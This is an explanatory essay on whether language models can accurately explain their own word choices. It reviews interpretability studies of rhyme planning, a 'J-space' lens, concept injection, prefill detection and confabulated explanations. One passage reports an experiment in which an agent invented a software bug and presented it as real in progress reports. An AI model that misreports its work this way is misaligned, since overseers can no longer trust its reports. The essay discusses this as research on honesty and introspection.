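Most plausibly, these models commonly carry a sound forward from the first line, and it influences the wording of the second to varying degrees. There is much less evidence that they choose a particular word before starting the line. The rabbit couplet is still the clearest case, and it comes from one model released in 2024.

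### What a model could truthfully say

Each pattern of results supports different answers to the question "Why that word?"

| What an intervention shows | "I chose it for the rhyme" | "I had the word in mind when I began the line" | "I built the line towards it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rhyme affects only the choice of the last word | True | False | False |
| An early representation of the sound causes the rhyme but doesn't prepare the words before it | True | False: it had a sound, not a word | False |
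| The sound also shapes the earlier words | True | False: it had a sound, not a word | Partly true: it was heading for a sound |
| A particular word is active early and shapes the earlier words | True, if the rhyme brought that word to the fore | True | True |

Gemma's "crunchy habit" belongs in the first row, and most of the Qwen couplets belong in the second. Maar and colleagues' test with the hidden first line supports the third row for many models. Claude's "rabbit" belongs in the fourth row, as does its line ending in "green", although the rhyme isn't what led Claude to "green". For that line, "I built the line towards it" would therefore be true, but "I chose it for the rhyme" would be false.

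When a model says it chose a rhyming word for the rhyme, it is therefore usually right. It is more likely to be wrong if it says it built the line towards that word. That explanation would be true of Claude's "rabbit" but false of Gemma's "habit", though both models were given the same first line. Even Claude might not give the right explanation. The 2025 study that found its plan for "rabbit" also found that Claude described the method taught in school for a sum it had worked out another way.

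## Which causes of a word can a model put into words?

A model's plan to use the word "rabbit" can shape a whole line of verse, yet the model may be unable to report that plan when asked about the line. It can give the plan as its reason only if the plan is in a form that can influence its answer as well as the poem. Many causes of a word may never take that form. Similarly, English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but many of them couldn't state the rule they are following.

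In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. They did the work at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

Their method starts from a tiny change to the activations at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and makes some words slightly more likely, either as the next token or later on, and others slightly less likely. The researchers measured such effects in a thousand passages of ordinary text and averaged them. The result for each layer $\ell$ is a table of numbers:

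$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each number in $h_{\text{final},t'}$ changes with each number in $h_{\ell,t}$. The $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and passages.

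To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and then convert the result into word scores, as the model does after its last layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

"Norm" rescales the vector, $W_U$ produces the scores, and softmax normally turns them into probabilities. The top tokens are the words that this activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say, but they may not be words it is about to write. For example, when the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, the lens listed "orange" partway through the word "crookedly".

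Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to say a word from an effect specific to one text. If a pattern of activations makes "velvet" more likely after "The night was" but not elsewhere, its average effect on "velvet" over a thousand unrelated passages will be close to zero. A pattern that makes "velvet" more likely across many texts will still show that effect in the average.

Each token therefore has its own pattern at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so a mixture of enough patterns could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few patterns at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of all activations that these small mixtures can produce. The J-space part of any activation is the small mixture closest to it, and the rest is the remainder. The remainder is much larger, since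 the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

### From soccer to rugby

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer" near the top, and Claude said soccer. When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, Claude said rugby. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts the J-space with a scoreboard, where changing the numbers doesn't change the game. If the J-space merely displayed a decision made elsewhere, the edit would not have changed Claude's answer.

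To test whether the rest of the activations could do the same, the researchers recorded Claude's full pattern for each concept and split it into a J-space part, which typically held only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one item for another in fourteen categories, using each part separately and scaling every change to the same size.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five outputs |
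|---|---|
| The J-space patterns for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space part of the two concepts | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space patterns fixed, so that later layers couldn't copy the new concept into them, swapping the remainder had no effect. They found a similar division when they injected concepts and asked Claude what it detected.

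Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from the method. The lens picks out patterns because they make words more likely, so the "Rugby" pattern is expected to make Claude say "rugby". Naming a sport is also much easier than explaining a choice. Stronger evidence comes from tasks where the same kind of swap changes what Claude says about a text but not how it writes.

### Writing Spanish and answering "French"

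The researchers gave Claude short prose passages that never named their language, then set it various tasks. In one example, the passage was in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
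| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap nearly every time, while the last two hardly changed. The Spanish words in the context can't alone explain why Claude kept writing Spanish, because they were also there when it called the passage French.

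"Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, including the continuation. A concept's presence there while a model writes is therefore not enough to show that it caused the words. Claude must also have represented the language in some other way, and that representation kept the prose in Spanish.

Suppose Claude continues the passage without any interference and a user asks why it wrote "noche" instead of "night". The answer "Because the passage is in Spanish" would be true. But if that answer comes from the label in the J-space and the word came from the other representation, the two agree only because both depend on the same passage. Similarly, a model might keep a poem colloquial through processes that never use the label "colloquial" and still describe the style correctly, even though its description isn't grounded in those processes.

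### Adjectives and line breaks

The label for Spanish was present but had no effect on the writing, and in other cases the label was missing. The researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and asked for that word. Claude answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words while Claude read the passage. When they asked instead what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared among the top words at three points in the same passage.

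The same contrast appeared with tense, spelling, register, tone and grammatical number. For Claude to continue a British passage with "colour", "British" did not have to appear in the J-space. In every example the next word suited the passage, so Claude must have been using the property even when the lens showed little or no sign of its name. These are single examples, but a larger test supports the finding about grammar. Past-tense sentences produced a strong signal for tense outside the J-space, while "past" ranked low in the lens's list.

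The experiment on line width has a closer parallel in verse. Claude read text broken into fixed-width lines and continued it, breaking its own lines at about the right point. This requires tracking the number of characters, yet the lens showed no numbers. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break either.

When the researchers asked for the width, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens's list at twenty points in the text. The same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Results were similar across eleven passages. The lens can miss things, but that is unlikely to explain why the count was absent from its list before, because the lens found it easily once Claude had to report it.

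A model that writes ten-syllable lines might keep count in the same silent way. If it then said "I was counting syllables", that could accurately describe the computation, even if the model had no count it could report while writing, as a poet counting on her fingers would. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test metre.

### The coming fight

Some causes of a word pass through the J-space. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it first has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appears in the J-space but not in the text, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

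A planned rhyme can work in the same way. Given "The soldier marched into the night," Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the line ended in "morning light".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence of planning than the last word, which would prove little alone because the researchers made the swap at every token, including the one just before the rhyme. "Coming" suits a fight and "morning" suits light, so the word at the end of the line affected the word before it. "Light" also appeared only at the end of the line, whereas "around" came out at the start in Jacopin's experiment with Gemma 2 2B.

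This is only one couplet, and "light" might have made "morning" more likely by association, without anything we would call a plan. Still, it goes further than the evidence from "rabbit". The older experiment showed that the features for the planned word influenced the line, but not that they were in a form the model could report. "Fight" was in such a form, so if a user asked Claude why it wrote "coming", it might be able to answer "because I was heading for 'fight'" based on the real cause.

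Gurnee and colleagues didn't ask Claude what word the line was heading for. The obvious next test would be to make the swap while Claude writes, stop it at "Prepared to face the", just before "coming", remove the swap, and then ask. Claude would have to stop there because the finished line gives the answer away. The researchers would then compare its answer with guesses from a near-identical model that had only read the words. If Claude named the swapped-in word more often than the other model did, its answer would probably have drawn on the plan.

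Avoiding a word may also depend on the J-space. In another experiment, researchers gave Claude a sentence that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but not France, and asked it to name a country the sentence was not describing. Suppressing "France" in the J-space's earlier layers made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, but Claude could still name France when asked which country the sentence described. A model that says it avoided the obvious word could therefore be describing a real cause, although here the researchers had instructed Claude to avoid it.

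### When the question supplies the answer

"Adjective" entered the J-space because of what the researchers asked, so a correct answer doesn't show that the information was already in reportable form when the model wrote the word. Asking a model "Was that meant to be an adjective?" may likewise introduce the label.

It also matters whether the question comes before or after the text. In the adjective experiment, the question came before the passage, so Claude could label the text as it read. When a user asks about a finished poem, the stored results for the poem's tokens can no longer change. If they don't include the label, the model has to produce it while processing the question. It could do this by just rereading the words, or by translating stored information that was not in a form it could report.

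If a model breaks a line at 46 characters and later answers "46", it is introspecting rather than confabulating only if the count that caused the break also led to the answer. It could instead have counted the characters again after the user asked, as a careful reader could. Both processes would give the same answer, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to alter the original count outside the J-space, without changing the text, and see whether the later answer changed.

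A user's wording can also put something into the J-space that doesn't fit the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-space, but a separate measurement of how Claude represented the code outside the J-space hardly changed. Real Python code changed that measurement a lot. They found the same result when they told Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, or that a noun was a verb.

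Mentioning a concept, even without any instruction, put it in the J-space on most trials. A leading question such as "Did you choose 'velvet' because it sounds luxurious?" would therefore probably make "luxurious" available for the answer, even if luxury had nothing to do with the choice. Asking "Why did you choose 'velvet'?" would at least leave the model to produce the reason itself.

Training a model on what to say when asked to reflect can also change what it writes when nobody asks. Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical principles that suited the situation. They then tested it without interruptions. One test asked for progress reports on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average score fell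 from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had also become more prominent in the J-space, and suppressing 176 related patterns brought the score back up to 0.22.

A developer could try the same thing with style by training a model to explain a preference for concrete images whenever someone interrupts it while it's writing a poem. If the model then used concrete images more often, learning the explanation might have made it true by changing the poems. Gurnee and colleagues didn't try this, and the effect on honesty may not carry over to style.

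### Writing without the J-space

To see how much the J-space contributes to ordinary writing, the researchers suppressed its ten strongest patterns at every token, sparing words the model was already likely to write next. This usually affected Claude's next word in ordinary text much less than it affected answers to questions like the one about the spider. The exceptions were words that depended on something Claude had inferred from the context without stating it, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species' name. With the patterns suppressed, the text stayed fluent but became more generic.

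Even the strongest suppression of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to judge whether a text was positive, recognise acceptable grammar or find an answer in a passage. But it made Claude's sonnets, summaries and translations much worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing suppressed. The quality of Claude's stories, as graded by Claude Opus 4.6, fell only modestly, but the story tests used a milder suppression, so we can't tell from these results whether sonnets need the J-space more than stories do.

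The stories lost some of their language of experience. The loss was clearer when the researchers asked Claude to imagine someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years. With the J-space suppressed, the reply was still detailed and about that person, but it read more like a log of events.

On this evidence, Claude can write a grammatical and coherent sentence largely without the J-space, but depends on it more for the rhyme of a sonnet or the inner life of a character. So when someone asks about a poem, the choices they are most curious about may be the ones with reportable causes. But suppressing ten patterns at once doesn't reveal which of them mattered to a particular word, or whether Claude would have known how they mattered.

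### What the lens can miss

Each pattern in the J-space belongs to a single token, so the lens works poorly for concepts that take several tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up only as "phot". Many terms for style have the same problem, since "half-rhyme" and "iambic pentameter" are unlikely to be single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues have built a version that covers longer words, but it sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of the steps that lead to it.

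A more basic difficulty is that the lens lists words without showing how they are related. If it showed "night", "light", "hope" and "rhyme" as a model began its second line, we would not know whether "light" was there because it rhymes with "night" or because it suggests hope. An explanation of the word choice has to include that connection. The model may represent it somewhere, and Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the J-space has structure of this kind that their lens can't show.

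The J-space also seems to have a small capacity. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Related words could share the space much more easily. A line of verse may depend on sound, metre, grammar, tone and imagery together, and probably not all of these can be reportable at once. But attention can retrieve earlier contents, so a later answer may draw on more than was present at any one moment.

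The researchers also have no rule for predicting which tasks will use the J-space. They call tasks that don't use it automatic, and suggest that a model needs the J-space when it has to use information in a way the context has just specified. Continuing a Spanish passage and naming a Spanish author are easy to classify, but choosing "velvet" over "still" could be either kind of task. A well-trained model might produce the richer word as automatically as it produces Spanish, or it might first represent something like "luxury" and use that to find the word.

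Nearly all the published evidence concerns four Claude models and comes from Anthropic, which makes them. Anthropic has released its code with a demonstration on open models, and invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of these experts, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. This makes it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude, but other groups have not yet established how many of the results on writing hold for other models.

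The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the search. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens outside awareness, and we become conscious of something when a shared workspace makes it available to many processes at once. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) calls the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. The two reviewers had some involvement in the work, since Anthropic revised its paper partly in response to their questions.

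They separate two abilities a model would need to explain why it chose a word. Global availability lets it use a piece of information for whatever task comes up, and self-monitoring lets it gather information about itself and reason with it. They think the J-space provides the first and shows preliminary signs of the second. With global availability alone, Claude could mention "fight" without knowing that "fight" was why it wrote "coming".

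Dehaene and Naccache also suspect that the J-space gives Claude only limited access to its own processing, much as human introspection is limited. They cite the sum that Claude explained wrongly, but say researchers have not yet documented the limit well enough.

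## Can a model tell whether it meant a word?

Suppose a poet opens a magazine and finds that her line "The night was velvet" has become "The night was velour". She knows at once that she didn't mean to write "velour", even if she has no idea why "velvet" occurred to her. Recognising an intended word takes less self-knowledge than explaining why it was chosen, so a model might be able to recognise the words it meant without being able to explain them.

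Researchers can put a model in the poet's position with a prefill, which is text they insert into the model's reply as if the model had written it. They then ask the model about a word it never chose.

### Disowning "bread"

In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey showed Claude models a short sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word it brought to mind. He filled in the model's answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

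The models could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, since bread has little to do with clocks. Or they might have used the results they stored while reading the sentence, which could include what they had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey changed the stored results without changing the text. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for 100 other words, and added the resulting pattern while the model processed the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 was then more likely to say that it had meant "bread".

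He ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with another Claude model judging whether each reply disowned the word.

| What Lindsey injected | When he injected it | How Claude Opus 4.1 responded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Usually called the word an accident |
| The pattern for the prefilled word | As the model read the sentence | Called the word an accident less often |
| The pattern for a different, random word | As the model read the sentence | Changed its answer less than with the matching word |
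| The pattern for the prefilled word | As the model read the question about its reply | Showed no similar change |

The model's answer depended on whether the word matched something in its activations from before the reply. A random word did not work as well as the matching one, so the model was not accepting whatever was in its reply after any disturbance. Injecting the pattern into the later question did not work, so the pattern was not simply making the model favor bread while it was answering.

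The effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the pattern slightly past the middle of the model's layers. Of the nine released Claude models he tested, the newest, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, showed the largest effect, though many of the others showed some. Anthropic announced the study in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), so the results may not hold for current models.

### An altered shopping list

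Opus 4.1 was wrong when it claimed it had meant "bread", because Lindsey had put the word there. But the mistake suggests that its answer depended on more than the word on the page. In Anscombe's example, it is as if Lindsey had added "bread" to the shopper's list, and the shopper then accepted the bread in the basket. A detective who watched only the basket would have given the same answer before and after the list changed.

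It's less clear what the injected pattern represents. It might be an intention to say "bread", or it might make the sentence seem partly about bread, so that "bread" looks like a natural response. Lindsey checked that models could still copy the sentence word for word during an injection. In a related test, they could also name the injected concept when he asked what word they were thinking about. So the injection had not overwritten the sentence, but it could still have changed what the sentence suggested.

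The difference hardly matters in this experiment, because the task was to say whatever word came to mind, but it would matter in a poem. When a model writes about a harbour at night, "lamp", "moon" and "ship" may all be active as it prepares to write "light". If someone replaced "light" with "lamp", a model that checked only whether the word fitted its earlier activations might say it had meant "lamp".

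When Opus 4.1 accepted a planted word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. Those explanations were confabulations, because the real cause was a pattern that Lindsey had added without the model's knowledge. In one of his two published examples, the explanation was plausible enough for the model to state confidently. In the "bread" example, the model began to explain the connection, recognised that its explanation was bizarre, and withdrew the claim. People in the Lund experiments made a similar mistake when they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected, although nobody had altered their memories and most of them had missed the switch.

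Lindsey's suggested mechanism would explain how a model could be right that it meant "starving" but make up its reason for choosing the word. He thinks some attention heads may compare the word in the reply with the word that the model's earlier activations favoured. The comparison would show how well the two match, but it would contain no information about why the model had favoured that word.

### Noticing a planted thought

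Lindsey also tested whether models could detect an injected concept without a prefilled word to compare it with. He told each model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own words.

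At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, where injections had no effect on whether it claimed a prefilled word. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow introspective abilities rather than one general ability.

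In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected pattern changed the model's words, but its reply did not identify the pattern. Similarly, the students who said "Tide" after learning "ocean-moon" did not recognise what had influenced their answer. A model could also fail to detect an influence on a poem it writes.

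The instructions also helped the model a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies showed signs that the model had noticed the concept. A user who asks about a poem doesn't tell the model which internal state to look for either.

### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including one about injected thoughts. The lack of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because this bias would be absent without an injection.

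Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found exactly this problem in a test with yes-or-no answers. They subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", with and without an injection, and took the difference:

$$\Delta L_{\text{adj}} = \big(L_{\text{yes}} - L_{\text{no}}\big)_{\text{injected}} - \big(L_{\text{yes}} - L_{\text{no}}\big)_{\text{not injected}}$$

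Some injections produced high accuracy, but they also shifted the scores for unrelated questions. That shift entirely explained the apparent detection.

Lindsey tested for this by asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections didn't make it say "yes" more often, but the answers were so obvious that a moderate push towards "yes" might not have changed them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore added debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, when they tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Those answers shifted by at most 8 percentage points, compared with 39 for the question about injection. Answers to trick questions shifted more, so a general push towards "yes" may still explain part of the effect.

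Opus 4.1 also named the right concept, which a push towards "yes" can't explain. But Lindsey considers this the less impressive part, because once the model has said it detects a thought, the injected pattern makes it likely to mention that concept anyway.

### When the model says no

A habit of saying "no" can hide what a model has detected, just as a push towards "yes" can make it seem to detect too much. The model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested almost always denied detecting an injection until they gave it a document explaining how earlier states could influence its answer. They also converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, but it fell sharply in the last few layers, so most of the information about the injection didn't reach the answer.

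They suspect that post-training may have taught the model to deny having internal states. They cite Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), whose *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found supporting evidence in other open models. Suppressing the activation patterns associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If post-training has this effect, "I have no access to why I chose that word" may be a learned reply, so we shouldn't treat it as a reliable report of ignorance.

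The prompt's wording also made a large difference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with five documents or none. They averaged the model's accuracy on trials with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 50.1% with an accurate description of the injection and no document, and adding the document about the mechanism raised it to about 70%. But with the same document, accuracy reached 84% when the prompt wrongly claimed that the researchers had retrained the model. The model apparently couldn't identify what kind of change had caused whatever it detected.

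The researchers also asked a vaguer question, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" The model scored 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text as long as the document about the mechanism. Under this wording, the model didn't need an explanation of how introspection might work. But this question is easier to answer without introspection, because injecting a concept may lead the model to name it without noticing anything about its own state.

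### Something odd, but where?

Singh and colleagues argue that detecting an injection may be no more than noticing that something is odd. They found, according to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, that models which seemed to detect injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from comparable changes to the input text. Lindsey himself thinks the model may have some way of detecting anomalies. Random patterns with no particular meaning also triggered reports in 9 of 100 trials when he made them strong enough.

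This objection is much weaker against the experiment with "bread". The pattern for a random word is just as out of place as the pattern for "bread", so a model that was only detecting oddness should have responded to both in the same way. If anything, noticing something odd should have made the model less likely to claim the word in its reply. But it became more likely to claim the word, and only when the pattern matched that word.

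Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that requires more than detecting that something is odd. They showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". A general bias towards saying "yes" wouldn't be enough to identify the right position. The researchers read the answer from the model's first output token, so the model couldn't rely on text it had already written.

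| Model | Named the correct position after an injection | Correctly answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. Accuracy was below that when the researchers injected random patterns of the same strength, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance. Accuracy also stayed low when the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text instead of injecting the concept into the activations, so in this task, at least, an out-of-place word didn't have the same effect.

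These figures show what the models can do under favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that model had located most accurately in earlier trials. Results also varied greatly with the labels. When the researchers numbered the words in a random order, Llama wrongly reported an injection in 87% of the trials without one.

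They then traced the answer to two small groups of attention heads. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names. To separate these roles, the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position from the router-head injection in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate-head injection in 3–5%.

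When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with their normal ones, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the router heads still had information about the injection's position. A model can therefore carry information about a change to its activations and still report that nothing happened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had seen something similar in the last layers of their model, but nobody has shown that the causes are the same.

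Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. That seems reasonable, but detecting an anomaly wouldn't help much in explaining a word choice in a poem. An editor who says "something changed in the fourth word" has noticed something real but hasn't explained why the poet wrote that word.

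### Recognising its own writing

A model might also deny that it meant a word because the word doesn't sound like something the model would write. Similarly, an experienced reader can often tell that a line isn't by a particular poet without knowing what the poet had in mind.

Models do respond differently to their own prose. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many:

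$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

H is about 1.28 for the invented probabilities after "The night was" (40%, 30%, 20% and 10%). It would be about 0.17 if "still" had 97% and the other three words had 1% each.

Five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A base model showed no such difference when reading text from its post-trained version.

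This may only show that a model becomes more confident when a text is predictable, not that it knew it had written the text. A model's own answer contains fewer surprises because it is made of words to which the model gives high probability. G. and Lindsey found an activation pattern that tracks how surprising the latest token is, and strengthening that pattern raised the entropy of what came next.

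Claiming to have written something is also different from continuing it confidently. In an earlier study cited in Lindsey's paper, Tim Davidson and colleagues found that models did not consistently recognise their own answers. The models chose whichever answer they considered best. Such a model might claim a good word that an editor had added and disown a weak one that it had written.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% of inserted passages that contradicted its preferences and none of the passages it had written itself. Mismatched style mainly affected whether models flagged a passage. But style can't explain why Opus 4.1 changed its answer about "bread", because the text was the same with and without the injection.

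G. and Lindsey changed stored results in a similar way, but without adding an artificial pattern. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. When they sampled many answers to requests like this, the post-trained model settled on the same topic much more often than the base model did, so it had in effect chosen a topic before writing the first word. When they began its reply with "Haggis is" and asked whether someone else had supplied the opening, the model usually said yes.

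Next, they replaced the keys and values stored for the user's request with those from "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The visible text stayed the same, but the stored results now suited an answer about haggis. Before the swap, the probability that the model reported a prefill was between 56% and 99% across five topics. Afterward, it fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

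They could also make the model deny writing text it had written. When the model had chosen a topic freely, they replaced the stored request with one about something else, and the model reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked for all eight topics they tried, though the best moment for the swap varied.

The swap could still work in both directions after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. This suggests that the model compares the answer with its stored results when someone asks, and doesn't record a judgement about each word as it writes. The activations that tracked surprise played no part in the verdict, so the model seems to use separate mechanisms to react to its own prose and to say whether it wrote it.

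G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as the model's intention, but those results also contain the request. After the swap, the model may behave as though the user had asked it to describe haggis, in which case an answer about haggis needs no explanation. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" is better evidence of a stored intention because the model could still reproduce the original sentence. The later experiment does have the advantage, though, of using states that arose naturally as a model read a request.

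### Words that nearly fit

Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter injected patterns in training, so these experiments may misrepresent what they can do in ordinary use. The prefilled words were also easy to reject because they didn't fit the context, such as "bread" in reply to a sentence about a clock. A user is more likely to ask about a word that suits the line.

Sampling makes that question even harder. If the random draw selects "velvet" when "still" was more likely, no one has edited the output, but the model's activations favoured a different word. If the model checks how likely a word was, as Lindsey suggests, whether it meant "velvet" is a matter of degree. "Velvet" should pass that check much more easily than "bread" and a little less easily than "still".

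Researchers could test this by having a model write a line, then replacing one word with others from the model's own probability list, some nearly as likely as the original and some much less likely. Each time, they would ask the model whether it had meant the word, and put the same question to a near-identical model that had seen only the text. If the first model's answers matched the first model's probabilities more closely than the second model's answers did, the first model would probably be using information it had stored as it wrote. It could then tell a user that "velvet" had been a serious possibility, but it might still not know whether that was because of the word's sound or its meaning.

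## Are a model's explanations made up afterwards?

A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When asked how it got that, Claude said it had used the method children learn at school, adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation behind the answer and found that Claude had added the numbers another way.

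### Two routes to 95

Claude had used two methods at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other used only the last digits to find that the answer ends in 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The explanation was therefore partly right, since Claude did combine the 6 and the 9. But carrying the 1 is how a person would do the sum on paper.

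Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training texts. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal numbers until its predictions improved, and many texts are easier to predict for a model that can add. Nothing in training forces the model's explanations to match how it adds. For example, the feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in a citation from the journal *Polymer*. The volume number was 36 and the journal's numbering counts from 1959, so the year had to be 1995. Training on such citations rewards a model for adding correctly, but they contain no description of how anyone adds.

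Verse presents the same problem. A model can learn to rhyme from poems, and to talk about rhyme from handbooks, criticism and interviews with poets, and it can have either skill without the other. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to write in one. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) reports the reverse in language models that can write rhymed verse. They often failed to recognise rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days", and grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" because they all end in the same letter. Such a model might rhyme "praise" with "days" in a poem and then give some other reason for choosing the word.

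One addition problem doesn't show that all of a model's explanations are like this. Addition has a standard explanation that appears in many texts, so the model had an obvious answer to copy. But most questions about a poem also have stock answers, since "it adds texture" or "it suits the mood" will fit almost any word.

### Explaining a choice that wasn't there

Claude misdescribed a method it had used, but Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested what models report when there is nothing to describe. Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which option they had chosen.

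Every run of the game had the same text up to that question, so the model's activations were the same too. If the model had already settled on an option, it would have been the same one every time. But the answers were spread across all ten options, so the differences between runs arose after the question.

| What came before the question | What the models reported |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly | Answers spread across the ten options |
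| A line in the prompt saying that the secret choice was number 8 | Number 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| A choice the model had sampled, which then stayed in the conversation | The same choice in about 99% of cases |

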